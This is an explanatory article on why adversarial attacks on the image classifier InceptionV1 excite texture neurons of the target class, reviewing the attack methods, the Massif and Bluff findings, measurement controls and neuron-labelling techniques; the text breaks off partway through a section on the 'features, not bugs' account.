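# Why Adversarial Attacks on Image Classifiers Activate Texture Neurons of the Target Class

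## What was seen when a classifier was made to call a panda an armadillo

An adversarial attack is a small, computed change to an input that makes a model give a wrong answer. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, programs that assign a photograph to one class from a fixed list. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trace the discovery of these attacks to earlier work by Szegedy and others. In that work, attacked images from ImageNet, a photograph collection researchers use to train and compare classifiers, looked the same as the originals to the human eye. Several networks of different design often misclassified the same attacked image.

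In 2020 Nilaksh Das, Haekyu Park and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology looked inside a classifier as an attack made it label giant pandas as armadillos. They found that some of the active neurons respond to scales, mesh and bumps. Armadillos have scaly, bumpy armour, but the attacked photographs still showed pandas, which have none. Possible explanations range from how the network recognises armadillos to which neurons observers choose to report.

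### From pixels to a class score

The panda experiments used InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, which Szegedy, Liu and colleagues built for the 2014 ImageNet competition and described in *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014). It takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers, and returns a score for each of 1,000 classes.

The classifier is a convolutional network. Its first layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position, a filter multiplies the values beneath it by its weights and adds up the products. If the sum is negative, the network replaces it with zero. The result is called an activation, and a large one means that the patch matches the filter's pattern well. Moving one filter over the whole image produces a map of activations, called an output channel. In this field, "neuron" usually means the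 whole channel, so a neuron responds to the same pattern wherever it occurs. The next layer applies its own filters to these maps, so its neurons respond to combinations of the earlier patterns. *CNN Explainer* (2020), an interactive tool that runs in a web browser, shows newcomers this arithmetic on real images.

After a few plain convolutions InceptionV1 has nine larger blocks, which researchers name mixed3a, mixed3b, mixed4a and so on up to mixed5b. Along the way the grid of positions shrinks and the number of neurons grows. Block mixed3a has 256 neurons on a 28 by 28 grid. Block mixed5a, where the panda story takes place, has 832 neurons on a 7 by 7 grid, and mixed5b has 1,024 on a grid of the same size. The network then averages each mixed5b neuron over its 49 positions and computes a weighted sum for every class *c*:

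logit(c) = b(c) + Σₖ w(c, k) · āₖ

Here āₖ is the average activation of neuron *k*, w(c, k) is the weight that connects it to class *c*, and b(c) is a constant. The logit is the score of the class, and the softmax then turns the 1,000 logits into probabilities that add up to one. Each neuron in mixed5b has a fixed weight for "armadillo", positive or negative. A neuron in mixed5a affects the armadillo logit only through mixed5b, and its influence can change from image to image.

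Researchers often use feature visualization to find out what a neuron responds to. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, start from random noise and repeatedly adjust the image to excite one neuron more strongly. Researchers usually also look at real photographs that strongly excite the neuron before naming it.

These methods show a rough progression through the blocks of InceptionV1. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) reports textures and simple patterns in the early block mixed3b, eyes, leaves and water in mixed4c, and patterns close to the final classes in mixed5b. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* lists candles, balls, brass instruments and traffic lights as typical of mixed5a, the second-to-last block. Mixed5a is therefore a late place to find a neuron that responds to a texture such as scales,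 but not implausibly late, since the same appendix reports complex texture detectors in mixed4e, one block earlier.

A neuron's name may not cover everything that excites it, because a name like "scales pattern" describes only what a person saw in the images that excite the neuron most. One neuron in mixed4e responds to turtle shells, but also to guitars and other fretted instruments. Carter and colleagues found a detector that seemed to respond to both the red stitching on a baseball and the teeth and pink mouth of a great white shark. When they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network's top answer became "great white shark".

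### How an attack steers the answer

The panda attacks are targeted, meaning the attacker chooses the wrong class in advance. The attacker starts with an image *x* of class *y* and looks for a perturbation δ, of size at most ε, that makes the model classify x + δ as the target class *t*, here "armadillo".

The size of a perturbation can be measured in two ways, and the choice affects what the perturbation looks like. The ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Under an ℓ∞ budget, every value in the image can move by the full ε at once, while an ℓ2 budget is shared among all the values. With 150,528 values and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, an attacker can move every value by about 0.0013, or a single value by 0.5. The same ε therefore allows a much stronger attack under ℓ∞ than under ℓ2.

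Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why such small changes matter. The model scores an image by multiplying each of its *n* values by a weight and adding up the results. Suppose the attacker shifts every value by ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. If the average size of a weight is *m*, the score rises by ε·m·n. The effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though each value still changes by only ε. For an input as large as InceptionV1's and an ε of 0.007, the score rises by about 1,050 times *m*. Random noise of the same size barely changes the score, because its positive and negative effects mostly cancel. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for the same attack to work. They demonstrated it on GoogLeNet itself, where an ε of 0.007, about the smallest step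 that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, was enough to change the network's answer.

The trick in its simplest form is the fast gradient method. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss for the target class, that is, how the loss would respond to a slight change in each pixel value. The loss L(x, t) is small when the model gives *t* a high probability, so the attacker moves the image against the gradient, once:

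x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, t))

The ℓ∞ version of the fast gradient sign method uses the same step size for every value. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) also lists an ℓ2 version, in which the attacker divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs. The values with the largest gradients then change most, and many hardly change. Carlini and Wagner point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that the fast method was designed for speed and does not look for the smallest perturbation that works.

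One step relies on one gradient, which holds good only close to the original image. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Whenever a step leaves the allowed region, the attacker moves the image back to the nearest point inside it (the projection):

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ − α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₖ, t)) )

Here α is the small step size and Π is the projection. For an ℓ2 budget, the attacker again divides the gradient by its length, and Π shrinks δ back to length ε if it is longer than that.

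Taking many small steps lowers accuracy much more than taking one. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) attacked Inception v3, a later network from the same family, aiming for the class to which it gave the lowest probability. They allowed each pixel value to change by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. A single step reduced the network's accuracy from 78.4% to 29.5%, and many small steps reduced it to 0.7%.

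In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD on handwritten digits and tiny photographs, starting from up to 100,000 random points around a single image. The final losses were nearly the same every time, but the perturbations were far apart, at angles close to 90 degrees to one another. If that carries over to InceptionV1, there is no single "armadillo perturbation" for a given panda, and a list of excited neurons from one image and one run could be partly an accident of that run.

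Neither formula contains a term for neurons or scales. The attacker changes the pixels to raise the probability of "armadillo", and any changes in mixed5a's activations result from those pixel changes.

### Scales, baskets and a brown bird

The first report came with *Massif* (2020), an interactive tool that displays the neurons and connections that an attack strongly activates or suppresses. Its worked example uses a targeted fast gradient method, at strengths of up to 3.5, to make InceptionV1 classify a giant panda as an armadillo. The paper doesn't specify the norm, so it is unclear whether 3.5 limits the change to each pixel or the size of the whole perturbation.

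Three neurons in mixed5a stood out, which the Georgia Tech group described as "scales pattern" (number 223), "baskets" (number 698) and "bumpy texture" (number 128). The tool also ranks neurons by vulnerability, meaning how easily the attack excites them, and "scales pattern" came first. Tracing connections backwards from "bumpy texture" leads to four neurons in an earlier layer that feed it. Two of the three descriptions are plainly textures. The third, "baskets", is an object, but a network could well recognise baskets by their weave, and it is unclear from the label whether the neuron responds to the weave or to the basket.

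Later that year, the group replaced the one-step attack with PGD in *Bluff* (Das, Park and colleagues, 2020), using an ℓ2 budget and varying ε from 0 to 0.5. They used sets of attacked images, more than 900 for a single class, and scored each neuron by its typical peak activation over a set. This is better than relying on a single picture, because PGD's results can vary a lot from run to run. The attack from panda to armadillo again excited neurons that they labelled "scales", "bumps" and "mesh". Both attack methods therefore activated texture neurons, at least for this pair of classes and this network.

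The attack also excited a neuron labelled "brown bird". Das and colleagues attribute this to the armadillo's shape and colour, since an armadillo, like the bird, is small, roundish and brown. That may be right, but they arrived at this explanation after finding the neuron, and one can find some resemblance between an armadillo and many things. If the bird neuron does contribute to the armadillo prediction, then the attack also raises evidence for body shape and colour, so texture is only part of what needs explaining.

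Their second example fits the idea of resemblance less well. The attack made the classifier label photographs of diamondback snakes "vine snake". Some of the excited neurons make sense. Several are important for both kinds of snake, and others respond to "green leaves" and "green bumps", which suits a green snake that lives among foliage. But the attack also strongly excited neurons for blue, such as one for blue birds, although vine snakes are not blue. Das and colleagues suggest that the attack uses the blue neurons as a detour towards the neurons for vine snake. They did not test this by blocking the detour, although they mention doing so as a possible defence.

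All of these observations come from what Das and colleagues call usage scenarios, in which an analyst picks a pair of classes, studies the display and notes what is interesting. The scenarios succeed in demonstrating a visualisation tool, but they are thin evidence about texture. They show that neurons with texture names become more active under attack, but not that their activation increases more than that of neurons for eyes, colours or body parts, because nobody sorted the neurons into such groups and compared them. They also don't test causation. In neither paper did the group switch off a neuron to see whether the attack would then fail, though both papers list that experiment, along with user studies, as future work. Das and colleagues have put Bluff's code and data online for anyone who wants to go further.

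### Many neurons for a weak attack, few for a strong one

Das and colleagues quantified one finding from Bluff by testing whether a stronger attack works through the same neurons as a weaker one. For the snakes, they compared ε = 0.1 with ε = 0.5 and kept the 30% most activated neurons in each layer. Among these, they counted the neurons that respond strongly to attacked images but not to ordinary photographs of the original or target class. They report the same comparison for two more pairs.

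| Original class → target class | Weaker attack | Stronger attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diamondback → vine snake | 28 | 9 |
| Giant panda → armadillo | 29 | 8 |
| Ambulance → street sign | 42 | 16 |

In each pair, the weaker attack involves roughly three times as many of these neurons. In the snake example, the image patches that excite them include spider legs, a blue bird and a car hood. Das and colleagues call the tactic "death by a thousand cuts" because an attack with little budget gathers small contributions from many unrelated features.

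The table is less helpful on the texture question than it looks, because it excludes by design every neuron that ordinary armadillo photographs also excite strongly, and a neuron for scales may well be one of those. It also doesn't separate the 29 neurons in the panda row into textures and other things. The counts do show that much of the activity under a weak attack bears no visible resemblance to the target class. Someone who looks through 29 such neurons and remembers only the two or three that look like armadillo skin will overestimate the resemblance.

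### Another panda, another story

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018) had already examined attacked pandas with a different tool and reached a different kind of answer. Their paper, *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, studied ResNet101, a 101-layer network that correctly identified 96.3% of their normal images and 0.9% of the attacked ones. Their attack was untargeted, so any wrong label counted as a success, and the network labelled one panda a "guenon", a kind of monkey.

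An expert using the tool AEVis compared 11 attacked pandas with the 11 originals to find the layer where their activations diverged. In that layer, he found a neuron for a black patch resembling a panda's ear, which was active for the originals but not for the attacked images. In the next layer, a neuron for the panda's face was also inactive for the attacked images. That explained why the network no longer classified them as pandas. To explain why it chose "guenon", a kind of monkey, he compared the attacked image with normal monkey photographs and found a strongly active neuron for a monkey's face, which responded to the top right corner of the picture.

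This analysis found ears and faces but no scales or mesh. It does not contradict the Georgia Tech findings, because the two studies differ in network, attack, final predicted class and method of choosing neurons. AEVis chooses them using gradients as well as activations. An untargeted attack also does not need to build up evidence for any particular animal. Still, the result is a reason not to treat texture neurons as the signature of adversarial attacks in general.

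When the expert went back to the corner of the panda picture where the monkey-face neuron had responded, he found a dark strip with a bright strip on each side, which is also a recognisable feature of a guenon's face. The neuron was named for the faces that excite it in ordinary photographs, but in this picture a few stripes were enough to excite it.

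## How to measure which neurons an attack excites and what they detect

To show that an attack on a panda excites a "scales" neuron, we need separate evidence that the neuron became unusually active and that it detects scales. In the guenon case, the monkey-face neuron was active, but its name was misleading.

### The excitation score

The score that Das and colleagues use in Bluff is simple enough to compute by hand. Run a panda photograph *x* through the network. Neuron *k* in mixed5a produces a 7 by 7 grid of activations, Aₖ(x). Keep only the largest of the 49 values:

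aₖ(x) = max over positions (h, w) of Aₖ(x)[h, w]

Do this for every photograph in a set S and take the median:

Iₖ(S) = median of aₖ(x) over all x in S

Then repeat both steps with the attacked photographs and subtract:

Eₖ = Iₖ(attacked) − Iₖ(benign)

A "benign" image is one that nobody has attacked. The attack excites the neuron if Eₖ is positive and inhibits it if Eₖ is negative. Suppose a neuron peaks at 2, 3 and 9 on three clean pandas, and at 6, 7 and 8 on the attacked versions. The medians are 3 and 7, so Eₖ is 4, even though the neuron became less active on the third panda. Das and colleagues chose the median because a few extreme images hardly move it. That is sensible, but it also helps to report the share of images on which the neuron's peak rose, which is two out of three here.

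A bigger drawback of taking the maximum over positions is that it ignores how widely a neuron is active. A neuron that reaches 10 at one position and 0 at the other 48 has a higher maximum than one that is 4 everywhere, but its average is about twenty times lower. In mixed5b, where the class scores depend on averages, the second neuron would have far more influence per unit of weight. This matters especially for textures, which repeat over an area. A real armadillo should excite a scales neuron across much of its body, whereas an attack might reach the same maximum with one small patch. Reporting the average next to the maximum would separate the two cases.

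Neurons also differ in their normal range. A rise of 4 is large for a neuron that rarely exceeds 2 on photographs, but small for one that ranges from 10 to 60. Dividing Eₖ by the neuron's standard deviation on ordinary photographs puts all neurons on one scale.

In each layer, Bluff then keeps only the 10 neurons with the highest median peak on benign images of the original and target classes, and the 5 highest on attacked images at each attack strength. Das and colleagues justify this by noting that a small minority of neurons have most of the large activations. But the five most active neurons may not be the five that changed most. If five neurons in mixed5a stay at 20, Bluff leaves out another that rises from 0 to 6. To find out whether texture neurons rise more than others, an analyst needs Eₖ for all 832 neurons in the layer.

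The last choice is which images to include. Bluff computes the attacked median only from images on which the attack succeeded. Suppose that an attack with ε = 0.1 makes the network classify 200 of 1,000 pandas as armadillos, and one with ε = 0.5 does so for 950. The 200 are probably pandas whose armadillo score was already fairly high. Comparing the two strengths then mixes the effect of ε with differences between the images, which may explain some of the fall from 29 attack-only neurons to 8. The benign median has a related problem because it covers all the pandas, not just those on which the attack succeeded. The remedy is to use only images on which both attacks succeeded and to compare each with its own clean version. Failed attacks are also worth scoring, because if the scales neuron's activation rises just as much in pandas that the network still classifies as pandas, that rise is not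 enough to change the classification.

In the last convolutional layer, a neuron's contribution to a class can be measured more directly, by multiplying its average activation by the weight that connects it to the class. A very active neuron can still contribute almost nothing if that weight is tiny. *Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) ranks all the neurons in the layer, 512 in its main example, by how much this product differs between images of the original class and attacked images. In InceptionV1, the same calculation gives each mixed5b neuron's exact share of the change in the armadillo logit, but it doesn't work for mixed5a, whose neurons have no fixed class weights. Li and colleagues, too, analyse only attacks that succeeded.

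### What to compare the score with

An excitation score means little without a baseline. One baseline comes from adding random noise of the same ℓ2 size to the same pandas and recomputing Eₖ. Any neuron that rises as much under this noise as under the attack is easy to disturb. But the effects of such small noise mostly cancel, so nearly every neuron will score close to zero, which makes this control too easy to pass. A harder control increases the noise until it changes the total activity of mixed5a as much as the attack did, then tests whether the same neurons score highest.

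Photographs of real armadillos are a second control. They show how active the scales neuron is when scales are present, and whether attacked pandas excite it less, equally or far more. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) illustrates why this comparison is useful. Its method, TCAV, uses example pictures of a concept such as "striped" to find a direction in a layer's activity, then measures how often moving in that direction would raise a class score. The "striped" concept scored high on real zebras. A one-step attack then made the network label a noise image and an ordinary non-zebra photograph as zebras, with 100% and 99% confidence. The distribution of "striped" scores for these images still differed from that for real zebras, so a network's use of stripes can look different from its use in real zebra photographs even when its confidence is near 100%.

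The control that bears most directly on the panda story is a change of target. If pandas attacked towards "school bus" also excite the scales neuron, then its rise has little to do with armadillos. With several targets, the part of the excitation that is specific to target *t* is

Eₖ(t) − average of Eₖ(t′) over the other targets t′

Dong, Su and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, used this kind of design on a large scale. They made ten attacked versions of each of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, aimed at the ten classes that their networks rated least likely. One neuron in VGG-16, a convolutional network, responded to bird heads in real photographs. The attacked images that excited it most included many kinds of objects, most of which the attack had caused the network to classify as birds. The neuron did not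 respond to real birds that an attack had caused the network to classify as something else.

So its activity followed the target class rather than the content of the picture. Dong and colleagues found the same tendency across layers, most strongly in neurons that respond to a narrow group of related classes. Neurons that respond to many unrelated classes, which they expect to detect colours and textures, followed the target less closely. A general texture detector should therefore be a poorer guide to the target than a bird-head detector, so it is risky to assume, without running the control, that the scales neuron's activity rose because the target was an armadillo.

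### Three texture neurons out of twenty

Even a clean list of strongly excited neurons needs a base rate, meaning the share of texture neurons in the whole layer. Assume for the sake of the example that 100 of mixed5a's 832 neurons are texture neurons. Someone who picks 20 neurons blindly will then get, on average,

20 × 100 / 832 ≈ 2.4

texture neurons. Finding three among the 20 most excited neurons is what chance would produce. Blind picking yields three or more about 44% of the time, and only at six or more does the probability drop below 5%. The verdict depends heavily on the assumed figure:

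| Texture neurons in mixed5a (assumed) | Expected among 20 picked at random | Chance of three or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 0.7 | 3% |
| 100 | 2.4 | 44% |
| 200 | 4.8 | 90% |

The same three neurons would be mild evidence in a layer with 30 texture neurons and no evidence in a layer with 200. So someone has to label the whole layer, or a random sample of it, before looking at which neurons the attack excites. The labeller should not know which neurons are on the list, because "bumpy texture" comes to mind more easily for someone already thinking of armadillos.

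The calculation also wrongly treats neurons as independent draws. Several neurons may respond to nearly the same pattern and become more active together, so three texture neurons may be one finding counted three times. Repeating the whole procedure with other target classes better shows how much the count varies.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, ran an untargeted PGD attack on ResNet-152 and scored each neuron by how much the attack changed the region of the image where it was strongly active. This score reflects a shift in location as well as a rise in activity. In each of four layers, they compared the most affected neurons, up to 100, with equally large random groups. In most cases the affected neurons matched human concepts better (*p* < 0.05), and the link between being affected and matching concepts was stronger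 in the deep layers.

The neurons that an attack disturbs seem easier to name than average, but observers may still merely be noticing the neurons they can name. The matching score was averaged over all concepts, so a neuron that overlaps a little with many concepts can score as high as one that clearly detects a single concept. Xu and colleagues also counted the detectors for each kind of concept, including textures, among the 100 most affected neurons. Colours and textures dominated in the early layers, and objects and parts in the late ones. Network Dissection, the labelling method they used, usually finds this same pattern across a network's layers, so the count alone doesn't show that attacks disproportionately affect either kind.

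### When the peak stays the same but moves

The excitation score compares only peak heights, so it can miss a neuron that responds to a different part of the image after an attack. Li and colleagues attacked cat pictures from the CIFAR-10 dataset until a network classified them as dogs. Neuron 403 in the last convolutional layer contributed about as much after the attack as before, so a ranking by change in activity would have missed it. But on clean cats it was active over the face, and on the attacked versions it was active over the feet or lower body. When dog pictures were attacked until the network classified them as cats, the neuron's activity moved from the feet to the face.

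Li and colleagues conclude that the neuron detects cat faces and dog feet, and that the attack pushes it from detecting one to detecting the other. The activation maps are consistent with this, but they are coarse. Each is a small grid of activations, enlarged to the size of the image and cut off at a threshold that the user can adjust. Analysts also chose the cases while exploring the system.

Their example of planes and cars is closer to the panda question. One neuron responded to the wheels of planes and another to the wheels of cars. After an attack from "plane" to "car", the plane neuron went quiet and the car neuron became active over the plane's wheels. The attack changed which neuron responded to wheels that were already in the image. Something similar could happen with a panda. Before concluding that an attack has created scales from nothing, one should check where the scales neuron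 is active. If it is active over coarse fur or bamboo leaves, the attack may be adding a little to a pattern already in the photograph.

### Checking a name against pictures

Das and colleagues show each neuron's feature visualization next to image patches that strongly excite it, and a person can use the two to label the neuron with a word such as "scales". Both kinds of picture show only what excites the neuron near its maximum. An armadillo photograph or an attacked panda may excite it only moderately, and at that level it could be responding to something quite different.

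Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a neuron's feature visualization can be unrelated to what the neuron detects in photographs. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1, including a classifier that tells photographs from synthetic images with 99.49% accuracy. For photographs the circuit passes on the original neuron's response, and for synthetic images it passes on the response of an unrelated neuron. The feature visualizations of the whole last layer then showed images the team had chosen, such as the Mona Lisa, while the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a ResNet-50 they used a different method to make all 512 neurons of one layer produce nearly the same visualization, with no loss of accuracy.

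The panda study did not tamper with its network, so the more relevant experiment is one that Geirhos and colleagues ran on an unmodified InceptionV1. They made feature visualizations for the output classes, where it is known what each unit should detect, and checked whether a synthetic "cat" image activates the same neurons as a photograph of a cat. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the synthetic image's activations were no more similar to those of real cats than the activations of flowers or pizzas were. The similarity increased in the last third, which includes mixed5a, but they point out that similar activity late in the network does not prove that the signal took the same route. They recommend using feature visualization to explore rather than to confirm, and always together with other methods.

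Feature visualization also needs care when used to study attacks, because it and adversarial attacks both follow gradients to change pixels, and both can use paths through the network that photographs rarely take. Even if a neuron's synthetic image looks scaly and an attack towards "armadillo" excites that neuron, real scales may not excite it.

The real photographs that most excite a neuron are a useful check on what it detects, but they can also mislead. Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, retrained AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, to keep its answers the same while lowering each neuron's response to the images that excited it most. In the fifth convolutional layer, every top image was replaced by another, and the network lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy. This took deliberate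 interference, but it shows that a network can do the same job when quite different images excite its neurons most, so the top images are a weak guide to what a neuron contributes.

The choice of images can also make a neuron seem to detect something it doesn't. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) looked for a unit that represents Brazil inside DINOv2, a large vision model trained without labels. They found one that was active on their Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet photographs that excited it most were of lamps. Had they looked only at their original pictures, they would have called it a Brazil detector. Someone who starts from armadillo images could mislabel a neuron "scales" in the same way.

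In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested how far people can trust their own impression of what a neuron detects. An established test shows participants images that strongly and weakly excite a unit and asks which of two new images will also excite it. The researchers replaced the strongly exciting examples with images from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants should then have been right 50% of the time, but they were right 60% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, apparently by working out what the unit does not detect. Scores on such tests therefore overstate how well people understand a neuron.

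In their main study, Colin and colleagues had 377 people either point to where a feature would be active in a new image or describe the feature in a few words. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, but their independent descriptions agreed least for that model. A simple check for the panda neurons would be to show the pictures for neuron 223 to several people who haven't been told about the armadillo and count how many write "scales".

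### Overlap scores

Network Dissection replaces the human judge with labelled images. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled a dataset called Broden in which people have marked objects, parts, materials, colours, textures and scenes. For each neuron, find the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset. Enlarge the neuron's activation map to the size of the image and mark every pixel above that level. Call the marked area M, and call the area that people labelled with concept *c* L. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), summed over images:

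IoU(k, c) = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

A score of 1 means the neuron is active exactly where people see the concept. Bau and colleagues call a neuron a detector for *c* if the score is above 0.04. When several concepts qualify, they keep the one with the highest score.

The method suits the panda question in one respect, since Broden's 47 textures include "scaly", "bumpy" and "meshed". But Broden labels textures only for whole images, with about 140 images per texture. A neuron could be active over a tenth of every scaly image and a tenth of every image of ten other textures. Its overlap with "scaly" would then be equal in area to 14 whole images. The union would be the 140 scaly images plus another 140 images' worth of activity elsewhere. The score would be 14 / 280 = 0.05, so the neuron would pass as a "scaly" detector although it responds equally to eleven textures. It would be named after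 whichever of the eleven scored highest. A neuron that responds only to scales, and only along their edges, would get a low score because the label covers the whole image.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the threshold on similar grounds. Even the best units that Bau and colleagues show reach an IoU of only about 0.3, they do not justify the cut-off of 0.04, and only a small fraction of units pass it even in ResNet, the network that did best. Bau and colleagues had already noted that other thresholds leave the ranking of networks unchanged. This supports using the threshold to compare networks, which was their purpose, but not to determine what a single neuron detects.

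Human raters checked the labels by looking at the 15 image patches that most excite each neuron and judging whether a label described most of them. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels that other people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 82% of the human-written labels but only 37% of the automatic ones, partly because Broden has too few words for simple patterns. A neuron that detects something absent from Broden gets either no label or the label of the closest thing Broden contains.

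Still, single neurons are a better place to look for concepts than random combinations of neurons. When Bau and colleagues mixed the 256 neurons of a layer by a random rotation, which keeps all the information in the layer, the number of distinct concepts that individual units detected fell by 80%.

### Sparse autoencoders

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, as with the unit for turtle shells and guitars in mixed4e. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and no single name is right for them. A sparse autoencoder tries to get around this by describing a layer's activity in different units. At one position in mixed5a the activity is a list of 832 numbers, *x*. The autoencoder turns it into a much longer list *z* in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds *x* from *z*:

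z = ReLU(W·x + b), x̂ = V·z + c

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to make x̂ close to *x*, while a penalty on the size of *z* keeps most of its entries at zero. Each entry of *z* is a feature, which ideally stands for one thing. An analyst can then measure which features an attack excites, using the same score and controls as for neurons.

Most of the recent work is on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches rather than using convolutions throughout. Stevens and colleagues show the main advantage of a feature over a labelled neuron, which is that one can set the feature to zero, rebuild the layer and see whether the output changes as expected from its label. In a bird classifier, suppressing a feature for a particular marking changed the predicted species.

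*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) compared ImageNet classifiers that read an autoencoder's features with classifiers that read the original activity. The autoencoder's features gave slightly higher accuracy for DINOv2 (83.8% against 83.2%), but lower accuracy for a ResNet, which is a convolutional network (78.3% against 80.1%). Olson and colleagues suspect that the ResNet's internal representation is too specialised because it learned from ImageNet alone. InceptionV1 also learned from ImageNet alone, so an autoencoder trained on its mixed5a layer might lose information too.

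Olson and colleagues also counted how many features correspond to a complete group of related classes, such as all the whales. Among 491,520 features from DINOv2, they found 479 that matched a group almost perfectly, compared with 6 among the same number of random directions and none among the 61,440 original units. The comparison with random directions makes the result convincing. However, only about one feature in a thousand matched, so a feature picked at random will seldom correspond to such a group.

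*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) studies a setting closer to the panda example. Sharma trained a modern convolutional network to tell aircraft families apart, then used a sparse autoencoder to split the 768 channels of its last feature layer, which has a 7 by 7 grid like mixed5a, into 8,192 features. Several features corresponded to recognisable parts, such as cockpits or the struts between the wings of biplanes. Others responded to a mixture of parts. For example, one responded mainly to the fairings under the wing but also to various parts of the fuselage. The features were also hard to locate precisely because each image had only 49 positions. An autoencoder thus reduces the problem of neurons with several meanings but does not remove it.

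It is hard to tell whether such features are any good. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared trained autoencoders with untrained ones, whose weights are random, and with purely random activations. One widely used score for whether a feature stands for a single thing was nearly the same for all three, and another measure was higher for the untrained autoencoder. Comparing features directly with human annotations did separate the three, but this unfairly favors larger autoencoders, because with more features, some will match any annotation by luck. This is the base-rate problem again, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size.

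Texture labels are especially prone to feature splitting, in which an autoencoder divides one concept among several features. Klotz and colleagues give the example of a "striped belly", which may be split into a feature for stripes and a feature for the belly region. Similarly, "scales" might be spread over several features that each activate only slightly more under attack, so none of them would appear in a list of the most excited features.

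In their strongest test, they used an image generator to change one attribute in photographs of birds and leave the rest alone, for instance turning a plain breast into a spotted one. They checked whether the features matched to "spotted" switched on and those matched to "plain" switched off. For some types of autoencoder, the larger versions matched the annotations better but did worse on the edited pictures, so agreement with annotations did not prove that a feature responds to the annotated attribute. The same test would work for neuron 223 without an autoencoder. One could edit photographs of armadillos to turn the armour into smooth skin, keeping the shape, colour and background, and see whether the neuron's activity drops. If the activity hardly changes, the label "scales" is wrong.

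## The possible explanations and what each predicts

Suppose that, on many panda images, an attack towards "armadillo" excites neuron 223 much more than the controls do, and that people who haven't been told about the armadillo still call the neuron a scales detector. We still wouldn't know the cause. Five explanations are worth separating, and several can be true at once.

### The network recognises armadillos by their skin

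The most obvious explanation is that the armadillo logit depends heavily on neurons that detect scales, because armadillos are scaly, so an attack that raises the logit also activates those neurons. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) argues that a classifier could in principle recognise the objects in ImageNet from texture alone. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) disputes that convolutional neural networks (CNNs) trained on ImageNet have a texture bias.

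An attack towards "armadillo" need not raise the scales neuron, because the logit is a weighted sum. If the class also has positive weights for a small rounded body and for brown, an attacker could raise those terms instead, or lower a neuron with a negative weight. The explanation therefore also has to claim either that the scales neuron has most of the weight or that a small change to the image can raise it a lot.

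### Texture neurons are easy to move

*Massif* suggests that an attack can manipulate some learned features more easily than others. Its example is that turning a "basketball" feature into an "orange" feature should be easier than turning it into a "truck" feature, since a basketball and an orange have similar shapes and colours. This example depends on the similarity of two features. The broader hypothesis relevant to the panda is that texture neurons as a group change more per unit of attack budget than other neurons, whatever the target class.

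Attacks may activate texture neurons because textures repeat. Tiny changes to thousands of pixels can all add to a pattern of scales, whereas an outline depends on where a few large shapes begin and end. This explanation is plausible but speculative. *Massif* ranked "scales pattern" as the most vulnerable neuron in one example, but that can't confirm the explanation because the attack targeted "armadillo". The neuron could rank first because its activation is easy to change or because the armadillo class depends on it.

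### The perturbation carries useful but fragile patterns

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, locate the cause in the photographs. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. How "furry" an image looks would be one. With two classes, labelled y = +1 for armadillos and y = −1 for everything else, a feature is useful if it goes with the label on average:

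E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if this still holds after an attacker has done the worst possible thing to each image within the budget:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

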